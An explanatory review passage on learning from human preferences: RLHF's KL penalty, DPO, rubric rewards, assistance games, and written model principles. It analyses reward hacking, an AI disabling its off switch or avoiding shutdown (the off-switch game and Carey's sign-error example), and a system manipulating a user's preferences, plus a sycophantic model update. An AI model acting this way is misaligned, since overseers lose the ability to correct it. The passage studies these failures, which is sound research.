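These results are harder to interpret than the robot experiments because there was no hidden true reward. The same kind of people trained the model and judged it. Ziegler and colleagues call such a test "perilous". It shows that the policy fits the evaluators' judgements, but not that those judgements capture what matters.

Narrower measurements give some independent support. On tasks where an answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced fewer toxic answers when told to be respectful, though it was no less biased. It did worse than GPT-3 on some public benchmarks, and the team narrowed the gap by mixing in more training on GPT-3's original data.

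The team also instructed evaluators to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". It therefore knew that it was not rewarding exactly what it wanted. The team claimed only that the model had learned the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers. The contractors had not written most of the prompts and often had to guess what the user meant.

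### A penalty for moving too far

The language-model projects added a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output away from that of the starting model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With the penalty, training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) × E[ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

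Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and r is the reward model's score. The policy gives the answer probability π(y|x), and the starting model gives it probability π₀(y|x). Both averages are over answers written by the policy. β is the optimisation strength, so a larger β weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many papers use β for the weight of the penalty, which is the inverse of β here.

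According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on and stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic. Evaluators in those tasks judged only the style, so part of the objective came from the starting model rather than from human comparisons.

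Endless rallies and incoherent text both occur because a reward model is reliable only near the examples it learned from. Fresh comparisons add examples of the policy's new behavior, while the penalty keeps the policy close to the existing examples.

The best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( β r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is right because, when the objective is written in terms of π*, it becomes (1/β) log Z(x) minus 1/β times the KL divergence between π and π* for each prompt. Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π* and the divergence is zero.

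Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a warm one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the plain answer 1 and the warm one 2. The best policy gives the warm answer 23% of the time when β is 1 and 69% of the time when β is 3, and the share approaches 100% as β grows. Each extra point of reward multiplies the odds of an answer by e^β.

In the formula, reward given by mistake has the same effect as reward an answer deserves. If the warm answer is no better than the plain one, the policy still moves towards it, and a larger β moves it further. This is how strong optimisation of a learned reward can reduce real quality. An answer the starting model would never give stays at zero probability, however high its reward.

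Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because there are too many possible answers. The projects above therefore approached the best policy step by step with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes small changes to the language model that raise the score.

### Training without a separate reward model

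Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning while keeping the same objective. They turned the formula for the best policy around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = (1/β) × [ log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + log Z(x) ]

This still contains Z(x), which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt have the same Z(x), so the term cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a person's choice that contains only the policy and the starting model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, adjusts the policy to reduce this loss for each comparison:

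loss = − log σ( (1/β) × [ log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) ] )

Here w is the answer the person preferred, l is the one she rejected, and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d) is the Bradley-Terry formula written for a difference d.

The earlier example shows that the two routes agree. With β at 1, the warm answer's probability rose from 10% to 23% and the plain answer's fell from 90% to 77%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about 0.84 and −0.16. They differ by 1, the same as the two rewards, and σ(1) is again 0.73. A policy trained this way therefore contains a reward function, which anyone can calculate from the original and trained models' probabilities.

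DPO raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, with the largest changes for pairs that the implied reward ranks wrongly. Without this weighting, the model's text could become incoherent. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue, with a much simpler training setup.

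Without a reward model, the policy still learns to pursue whatever evaluators tend to choose. But standard DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so evaluators never see what the policy starts to do during training. The Pong experiment suggests that this is a risk, although DPO's built-in KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, and developers can collect new comparisons and train again.

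In both DPO and RLHF, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Comparisons can therefore show which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good. For example, if both answers to a medical question are dangerous, the comparison still marks one as better.

### Preference rewards beside other signals

Developers now combine preferences with other kinds of reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using fixed rules for answers that a program can check and a learned reward model for requests such as creative writing. DeepSeek later used the same split for R1. The V3 reward model also checked free-form answers against a known correct one. DeepSeek made exploitation of this model less likely by training it on preference data that included the reasoning behind each judgement.

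DeepSeek used preference rewards only at the end of R1's training. As further precautions, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, it kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of the winning and losing answers, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long ones. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. Another language model had judged the pairs, so human preferences entered this part of the training only indirectly.

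A newer approach breaks quality down into a list of criteria, called a rubric. A rubric for a condolence letter might ask whether the letter mentions the dead person by name and whether it avoids giving advice. A language model checks each criterion, and a program combines the results into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists rubrics alongside human feedback and verifiable rewards as a way to train language models, and explains that researchers turned to rubrics for open-ended tasks where an answer isn't simply right or wrong. The reward depends heavily on how good the checking model is.

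Some methods mix these signals. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a rubric, an overall judgement and checks written in code. The paper cites recent technical reports, including 2026 reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as evidence that such combinations matter in large-scale training.

Human comparisons can also help decide what goes into a rubric, which is a written objective that anyone can read. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric for each research question. The model earns reward when its rubric scores the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. It also earns reward for the rubric's format and for its quality as judged by a language model, but only the first signal comes directly from human comparisons of reports. *Alternating Reinforcement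 Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses preference pairs to train both the model that writes the rubric and the model that applies it.

People can delete a bad criterion from a learned rubric, but both methods reward a rubric for predicting which answer evaluators chose. If evaluators chose a report because it sounded authoritative, a rubric that gives points for an authoritative tone will predict their choices well.

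## The case for treating human judgements as evidence about an unknown goal

When developers fit a reward model or a rubric to people's choices, the policy treats the result as its goal, including any mistakes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed the idea with him there, think an agent should instead pursue what the person actually wants, stay uncertain about what that is, and treat her words and actions as evidence. Her choice between two answers is then one piece of evidence among many, and the agent can allow for the chance that she misread one of the answers.

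*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier method that infers people's goals from their behaviour. First, a robot that watches someone every morning may correctly infer that she wants coffee, but its goal should be to help her get it rather than to get coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that she acts as efficiently as she would alone. Someone who hopes the robot will take over the coffee-making would slow down, explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare supplies.

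### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced passive watching with a two-player game, which later papers call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and a parameter θ represents what the human wants. She knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior, which gives a probability to each possible value. Both players receive the same reward, and together they try to maximise

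E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, h_t, a_t; θ) ]

Here s_t is the situation at step t, h_t is the human's action, a_t is the robot's action and γ is the discount factor. The average covers the possible values of θ as well as chance events. The reward depends on θ and not on the human's opinion of the robot, so within the game the robot gains nothing by merely seeming helpful. The definition keeps θ fixed, so it does not cover people whose preferences the robot can change.

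The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach. Suppose a human and a robot make office supplies, where each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person acting alone would make two staples. But the robot would take this as a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 random reward functions, demonstrations chosen to teach also gave the robot a better estimate of the reward than expert demonstrations did.

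Christiano and colleagues write that their 2017 method could be seen as an instance of this game in which the human may only state preferences. She can't demonstrate the task, correct the agent halfway through or explain her choice. The agent also uses its uncertainty only to choose which clips to compare, because its policy maximises the average of the three reward models.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot can learn nothing more about θ, its best policy is to maximise reward for the average θ under its beliefs. So for a robot that maximises expected reward, uncertainty about θ changes behaviour only while the robot can still learn more about it, for example by asking, waiting or letting a person step in.

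### Reading a written reward as evidence

The same approach works when a designer does write the objective down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as an observation about what the designer intended. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt and never thinks about lava. Her reward function therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that later encounters lava and takes the function literally may drive into it.

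The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well where they tested them:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp( k × true value of the behaviour it produces in training )

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and k is larger for a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule converts this into a probability for each possible true reward. On maps without lava, a reward with a huge penalty for lava produces the same behaviour as one with no penalty. Alice's choice therefore gives no information about lava, and the robot's estimate of lava's value stays as uncertain as it was at the start.

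Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare another of their tests with the loophole in OpenAI's boat race. In the test, two sensors give matching readings of the terrain on every training map but different readings on lava. A robot using inverse reward design can't tell which sensor Alice meant it to follow, so it goes to a target where the readings match.

In their simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It did so even when Alice had built no lava detector and the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each square. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

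To keep the robot out of the lava, the researchers had to combine its uncertainty with a rule that it sample several likely reward functions and plan for the worst of them. A robot that follows this rule avoids everything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold in their example. They expected the uncertainty to be more useful for asking the designer follow-up questions. Their method also considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and they simulated Alice's mistakes instead of studying real designers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes less about the true reward, since the agent needs only a prior over the possibilities and a feasible way to update it.

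### Why an uncertain agent would accept a veto

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't achieve the goal once someone switches it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot would do better not to disable its off switch. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to the human, U. It can act at once and get U, switch itself off and get 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

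Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −8. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the action when it's worth +10 and veto it when it's worth −8, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference of 3.2 is the expected loss that her veto prevents. Deferring to such a person never lowers the expected value, and raises it whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

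Now suppose she decides wrongly at rate e, whatever the stakes. She vetoes some good actions and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e

The value of waiting falls to 2.8, the value of acting at once, when e is about 0.35, so the robot does better by acting at once if her error rate is above about 35%. At 50%, her veto is random and waiting is worth 1.4, half as much as acting. The robot has no reason to protect a switch that lightning might trip, because a press carries information only if it depends on the action's value.

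Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mainly when little is at stake, which favours deferring more than a constant error rate would. They still find cases where the robot shouldn't defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the person first signals her preferences. If she isn't fully rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch working, but uncertainty isn't always enough.

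### An agent that has learned enough

The robot has less reason to defer as it learns. If it becomes 90% sure that the action is worth +10, acting at once is better if the person errs more than about 8% of the time. At 99% certainty, the threshold is about 0.8%. A robot that is certain will ignore anyone who makes any mistakes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection against Russell's group and calls it the problem of fully updated deference, meaning that the agent defers only until it has learned what it can from people.

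The agent may not need to wait for human judgements. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. If the robot could disable the switch, find out the action's true value for itself without any loss, and then decide, it would get 6, the same as if it relied on a faultless person and more than if it relied on a fallible one.

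One reply accepts the conclusion because, as with the toddler, overriding a person who is about to make a mistake serves her own goals if the agent really does know what she wants. But an agent that knows her preferences can still be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that she may know a fact about the world that the agent lacks, so the agent may choose something she can see will be disastrous.

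Designers could also make the agent more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In the off-switch model, this gives the agent more reason to defer but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* calls it an open question whether designers can find priors that favour deferring without this loss.

The first reply holds only if the agent's confidence is justified. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022) illustrates the objection with an imaginary AI that tries to optimise human preferences and decides to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. An agent uncertain only about the colour could sincerely ask people which colour they prefer and never ask whether they want paperclips.

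### Errors in the agent's own model

Carey (2017) gives a numerical example of this problem in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning). In his game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky option is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50, and a safe one is worth 1. In one game in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky option whatever it learns about θ and whatever the person tells it.

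θ is 1 and the robot is faulty in 5% of games, and each of these games costs 50, for an average loss of 2.5. The other games can add at most 1.45 to the average, so the person expects to lose however she plays. An instruction to shut down doesn't help. The faulty robot values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at more than 0, and it treats the instruction as evidence about θ, which can't change that order.

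Carey then tries some repairs. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown instruction, the person can order the safe course and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which the button doesn't work, it will. If the designers instead offer a large reward for shutting down, even a working robot shuts itself down and does nothing useful. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would otherwise have received, it will still avoid the button for a trivial gain.

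The earlier proofs don't cover these cases because they assume that the robot updates its probabilities correctly from a correct model. Carey argues that designers are unlikely to achieve this, because reasoning over every possible set of values would take too much computation, and any shortcut can contain errors. A shutdown button is most needed when other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on those safeguards working.

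An agent with a fixed objective and the same sign error would resist shutdown too, so Carey's games don't favour either of the other approaches. They show that uncertainty about θ protects people only from the mistakes that the agent's model allows for. Carey suggests combining a small shutdown module, whose code people can verify, with an agent that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks describing such a system within the assistance-game framework is "quite feasible", though he doesn't construct one.

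### Telling a goal from a mistake

To infer people's goals from their behaviour, an agent needs some idea of how goals lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can't learn this from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. A pair (p, R) explains her behaviour π if p(R) = π.

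For any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. A man who smokes every day may want to smoke and be good at getting what he wants, or he may want to stop and be bad at getting what he wants. He may also want nothing and act from habit, which corresponds to a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Watching him for longer can't show which is true, because the proof already assumes the agent knows exactly what he would do in every situation.

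Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair of reward and planner doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a few symbols to the program and leaves the behaviour unchanged, since someone who wants the opposite and always acts against her wants does the same things. Empty explanations, such as the one based on habit, are among the shortest.

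They also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer, because it has to include detailed facts about bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they'll pay for wine.

In preference training, a vote for clip A over clip B is evidence that the evaluator prefers A only if she tends to vote for what she prefers. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that she does. The votes alone can't confirm this, because an evaluator with the opposite reward function who always picked the clip she liked less would produce the same data.

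People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person has made a mistake, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that an agent given a few of them could learn the rest from data. Designers would have to choose those few, as they choose the terms of a written objective, and an agent given a false one can become confident in the wrong goal.

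Even a perfectly rational person's actions can be ambiguous. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an action that is best under two different goals. Suppose that filling the kettle is the only sensible way to start making tea but one of two ways to start making coffee. An observer who began with even odds and saw someone fill the kettle should put the chance of tea at two-thirds, and that one choice would not justify a higher figure even if the person were perfectly rational. The paper proposes a form of teaching, in which the person chooses her action with the robot's inference in mind and the robot interprets it accordingly.

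### From toy games to Minecraft

Assistance games are also hard to solve, because the robot has to plan over everything it might learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced the complexity by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. Even so, researchers mostly studied small grid worlds with about ten possible goals.

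In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger problem. A person builds a house in a version of the block-building game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and has ten block types, over 20,000 possible actions and more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain 1 point when either places or breaks a block correctly, and lose 1 when either does so wrongly.

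An assistant trained with PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for its language models, learned to build little or nothing because it didn't know the plan and usually placed blocks wrongly early in training. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do. Its neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions.

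The researchers first tested the assistants with a program that imitated human players:

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Simulated humans trained only to maximise reward predicted real players poorly and built far too fast. One finished 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for people. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by combining planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 building sessions. This is a practical answer to Armstrong and Mindermann because the researchers assumed that people pursue the displayed plan and used data to learn how they do it.

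In the final test, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it once alone and once with each of three assistants, in random order. They rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving an expert human 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an assistant trained by imitation 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest.

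These results show that the approach can work with a vast number of possible goals. They don't show that it beats RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues ran no full RLHF comparison. Their reason was that evaluators would struggle to judge single actions, more than half of which just move the assistant around. The imitation-trained assistant was a weaker baseline, which had learned its helping behaviour from only nine sessions with an expert.

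The training also used the true plan to calculate the reward. The assistant was uncertain which house the person wanted, but the designers had specified what counts as a correct block, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when that specification is wrong.

For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose a game in which one model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges from the task description whether the assistant completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get little reward if the judge saw the failure. For coding, hidden tests could serve as the judge. The reward would then depend on a better-informed check instead of the user's approval, though the assistant could still gain by deceiving that check.

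*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has since adapted the game to conversations. Its agent represents possible intentions in ordinary language and weighs what it could learn from a question against the effort the user would need to read and answer it. To do this, it needs a model of what a user with a given intention would say, so its conclusions still depend on assumptions about how people express what they want.

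## The case against taking preferences as the goal

An agent in an assistance game is unsure what the person wants, but its goal is still to give her what she wants. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this is the wrong goal for a general-purpose system. They call the view they oppose the preferentist approach, and divide it into four claims:

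- People act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as it can.
- A system that serves many people should satisfy some total of their preferences.

Researchers need not hold all four claims. But RLHF, DPO and inverse reinforcement learning all assume that a reward function describes what people prefer, and that maximising it leads to good behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still collect preferences, but would treat them as information about people's values and reasons.

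### The reasons behind a preference

In the technical sense, a preference only ranks two options. Suppose an evaluator prefers an answer that is both honest and kind to one that is neither. Her choice doesn't show which quality she would want if an answer could have only one. To predict that, an agent would need to know what she means by honesty and kindness and how she weighs them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs the values against one another, and then acts. The weighing can fail to produce a preference. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither. If she were indifferent between them, an extra $100 a year in the second country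 would make her prefer it, but it probably wouldn't.

Her preferences are then incomplete, so no utility function represents them. An agent that fitted a utility function to her choices anyway could steer her towards one country before she had formed a preference.

They also offer a partial answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from her mistakes. An agent could assume that people's mistakes mostly come from saving time and effort. It would then give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer, and would have a reason to reject the theory that a person always acts against her own wishes. Designers have to supply this assumption too, though psychologists can test it.

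Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function can be a good enough approximation for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people readily trade one value against another. They think the approximation fails for an assistant that helps someone over years and in every part of life. Their paper is a review with no new experiments, so it doesn't show how much harm the approximation does.

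### Rationality without a utility function

A preferentist could admit that people don't maximise utility but insist that an advanced AI system would, because otherwise others could exploit it. Suppose the emigrant has a visa for the secure country. Someone offers to swap it for the right to stay in the democracy, and she accepts, since she has no preference between them. Then someone offers her the visa back for $100. She doesn't prefer staying in the democracy to having the visa and $100 less, so she accepts again, and ends up with the visa she started with and $100 less.

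She can avoid this loss without ranking the two countries if she refuses any option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the secure country, she won't take it back with $100 less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this reply from work by Thornley and Petersen in 2023, and conclude that a rational agent can leave some options unranked. They add that many utility functions would take an impractical amount of computation to maximise exactly. Almost any behaviour, including doing nothing, fits some utility function, so the theory alone predicts little about what an AI system will do.

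Gaps in an assistant's preferences could even make it safer. Suppose an assistant's reward depends on the user's current instruction, and it maximises its total reward over all her instructions. It can then gain by persuading her to ask for easier things. It would have no such incentive if it ranked outcomes only under the same sequence of instructions and had no preference between sequences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build this into a system at scale.

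### An agent that changes what a person wants

The assistance game keeps θ, the parameter for what the human wants, fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) present a model in which θ can change at each step, partly because of what the agent does. Here θ includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as her beliefs and emotions. Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, is one of the co-authors.

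In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original views. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to Bob whatever he believes, and that the system acts five times. The total reward depends on which Bob rates the steps:

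| Whose ratings count | Conspiracy theories at all five steps | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −500 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 500 | 0 |

The system scores well on the second and third measures by changing what Bob wants. The later Bob does like the result, so the system doesn't have to deceive him about his satisfaction.

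Most people would side with the earlier Bob. But suppose the system gives him piano lessons, which he hates at first and comes to love. The numbers could be the same, yet the later Bob now seems the better judge. Carroll and colleagues conclude that mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right objective, so someone has to decide which changes in a person are acceptable.

Always going by a person's earlier preferences doesn't solve the problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life. An assistant that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he became.

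Designers could instead make the agent plan only a short way ahead. Over two steps, the agent gains nothing on the second measure by changing Bob (−100 + 100 = 0), and it makes a net gain only from the third step. However, a longer horizon helps with clickbait, which brings an immediate reward but loses the user's trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The most cautious lets the agent act only if every version of the person that the agent could bring about rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This would protect Bob from conspiracy theories but also deny him the piano lessons. Each of the other seven can lead to undesirable influence or make the agent too cautious to be useful.

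Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF for language models most resembles the third measure, since evaluators rate an answer after reading it. If the answer changes an evaluator's mind, the rating reflects the new view. The comparison is loose, because the evaluator is usually not the user and reads only briefly. The examples are also simplified and use invented numbers, so they show that these failures are possible but not how often they happen. But Carroll and colleagues assumed that the designer knew all of Bob's preferences and how they would change, so measuring preferences better wouldn't remove the difficulty. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

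### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training a system to meet the standards of its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without claiming to know which is best. It respects her values, which may take priority over her immediate requests, and lets them change without manipulating her. It also refuses to harm others for her.

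The people affected should agree on these standards. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that could write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up their answers would favour building it. But the users were asked only about their own enjoyment, so a negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people with different values can agree on such limits more easily than on how to rank every outcome.

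When people can't agree, they suggest using standards that people would hypothetically accept, or letting each group run its own system if that does little harm to outsiders. Disagreement is most dangerous when one group's system harms others. In those cases, they can only hope the parties will negotiate at least minimal safety standards.

They also argue that RLHF already works partly this way. InstructGPT's contractors judged how well each answer met OpenAI's criteria, and may have preferred a different answer for themselves. On this view, comparisons are examples that teach a model a standard, and a contractor who picks a pleasant but false answer has made a mistake.

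This gives developers a reason to reject a judgement that people sincerely made, but it doesn't settle Bob's case. A good assistant may introduce someone to the piano but must not manipulate him, so the standard has to separate acceptable influence from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues found no general way to do this.

### Written principles in practice

Developers have begun to write such standards down. In 2022, Anthropic published a training method called Constitutional AI. A language model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, then trains on the revisions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and these comparisons train a reward model. The principles replace many human judgements about harm, but the policy still learns from preferences between answers, which a model now supplies.

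OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, first released in May 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. According to the *Model Release Notes*, the order since September 2025 has been root, system, developer, user and guideline, and nobody can override the root rules in a conversation. A user's wishes therefore count for a lot, but only within limits OpenAI has set.

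In its Model Spec, OpenAI explicitly rejects pleasing the user as a goal. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported on the February 2025 version, in which OpenAI wanted the assistant to be a firm sounding board, not a source of easy praise. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if the user sees it as a companion. It also added examples of how to acknowledge the feelings of someone with delusions without reinforcing the beliefs. In August 2026, it clarified how a model should handle questions based on false or unsupported premises.

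Anthropic took a different approach in January 2026, when it replaced the principles for its Claude models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes a move from a simple list towards teaching the model how to think. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains why the company wants certain behaviour and relies heavily on judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions. It treats concern for the user's wellbeing as part of being helpful, so Claude should avoid flattery and shouldn't foster reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest.

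Both documents thus try to separate helping people from winning their approval, but publishing a principle doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) points to OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which made the model excessively sycophantic although the Model Spec prohibited this. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released a set of tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). They call it a "north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems.

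### Are prohibitions easier to learn?

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues that developers should concentrate on what people reject. Which answer is better depends on who is asking, what they know and what they will do with it, and these factors interact. An expert wants less detail than a beginner, for example, which changes what counts as concise. No finite set of comparisons can capture all this, so a model learns a shortcut such as agreeing with the user. A false statement, by contrast, is false whoever asks. Cheng claims that prohibitions are separate, checkable and finite in number, and that each new one rules out more bad answers without allowing any that were already ruled out. With enough prohibitions, almost any remaining answer should be acceptable.

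Cheng's paper relies on earlier results instead of new experiments. The most striking result comes from Negative Sample Reinforcement, which penalises a model's wrong answers and never rewards its right ones. It matched methods that use both signals, including PPO, on the MATH and AIME mathematics tests. Penalising wrong answers shifts their probability to other answers that were already fairly likely, and many of those are right.

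This is good evidence that penalties can be enough when a program can identify errors and the model already has some ability. It is much weaker evidence about human prohibitions, because the penalties came from checking answers to maths problems. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from the same kind of check, but with rewards as well as penalties, so the result may depend more on the check being reliable than on the signal being negative.

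Cheng's other evidence is weaker. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, one of the methods cited, learns from answers labelled desirable as well as undesirable. Another, Distributional Dispreference Optimization, learns from answers that people rejected, but rejecting one of two answers requires the same judgement as preferring the other. Cheng also attributes the lower sycophancy of Claude models to Constitutional AI, but commercial models differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Cheng's prediction that more capable models give shorter and denser answers is based on what the paper calls "informal observations".

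The distinction is also unclear. "Answer in French" is a positive instruction, but "don't answer in any other language" has the same effect. Many prohibitions depend on context too. A request for the lethal dose of a drug means something different when it comes from a pharmacist than when it comes from someone in despair, so a rule against giving dangerous information can't be applied without knowing who is asking.

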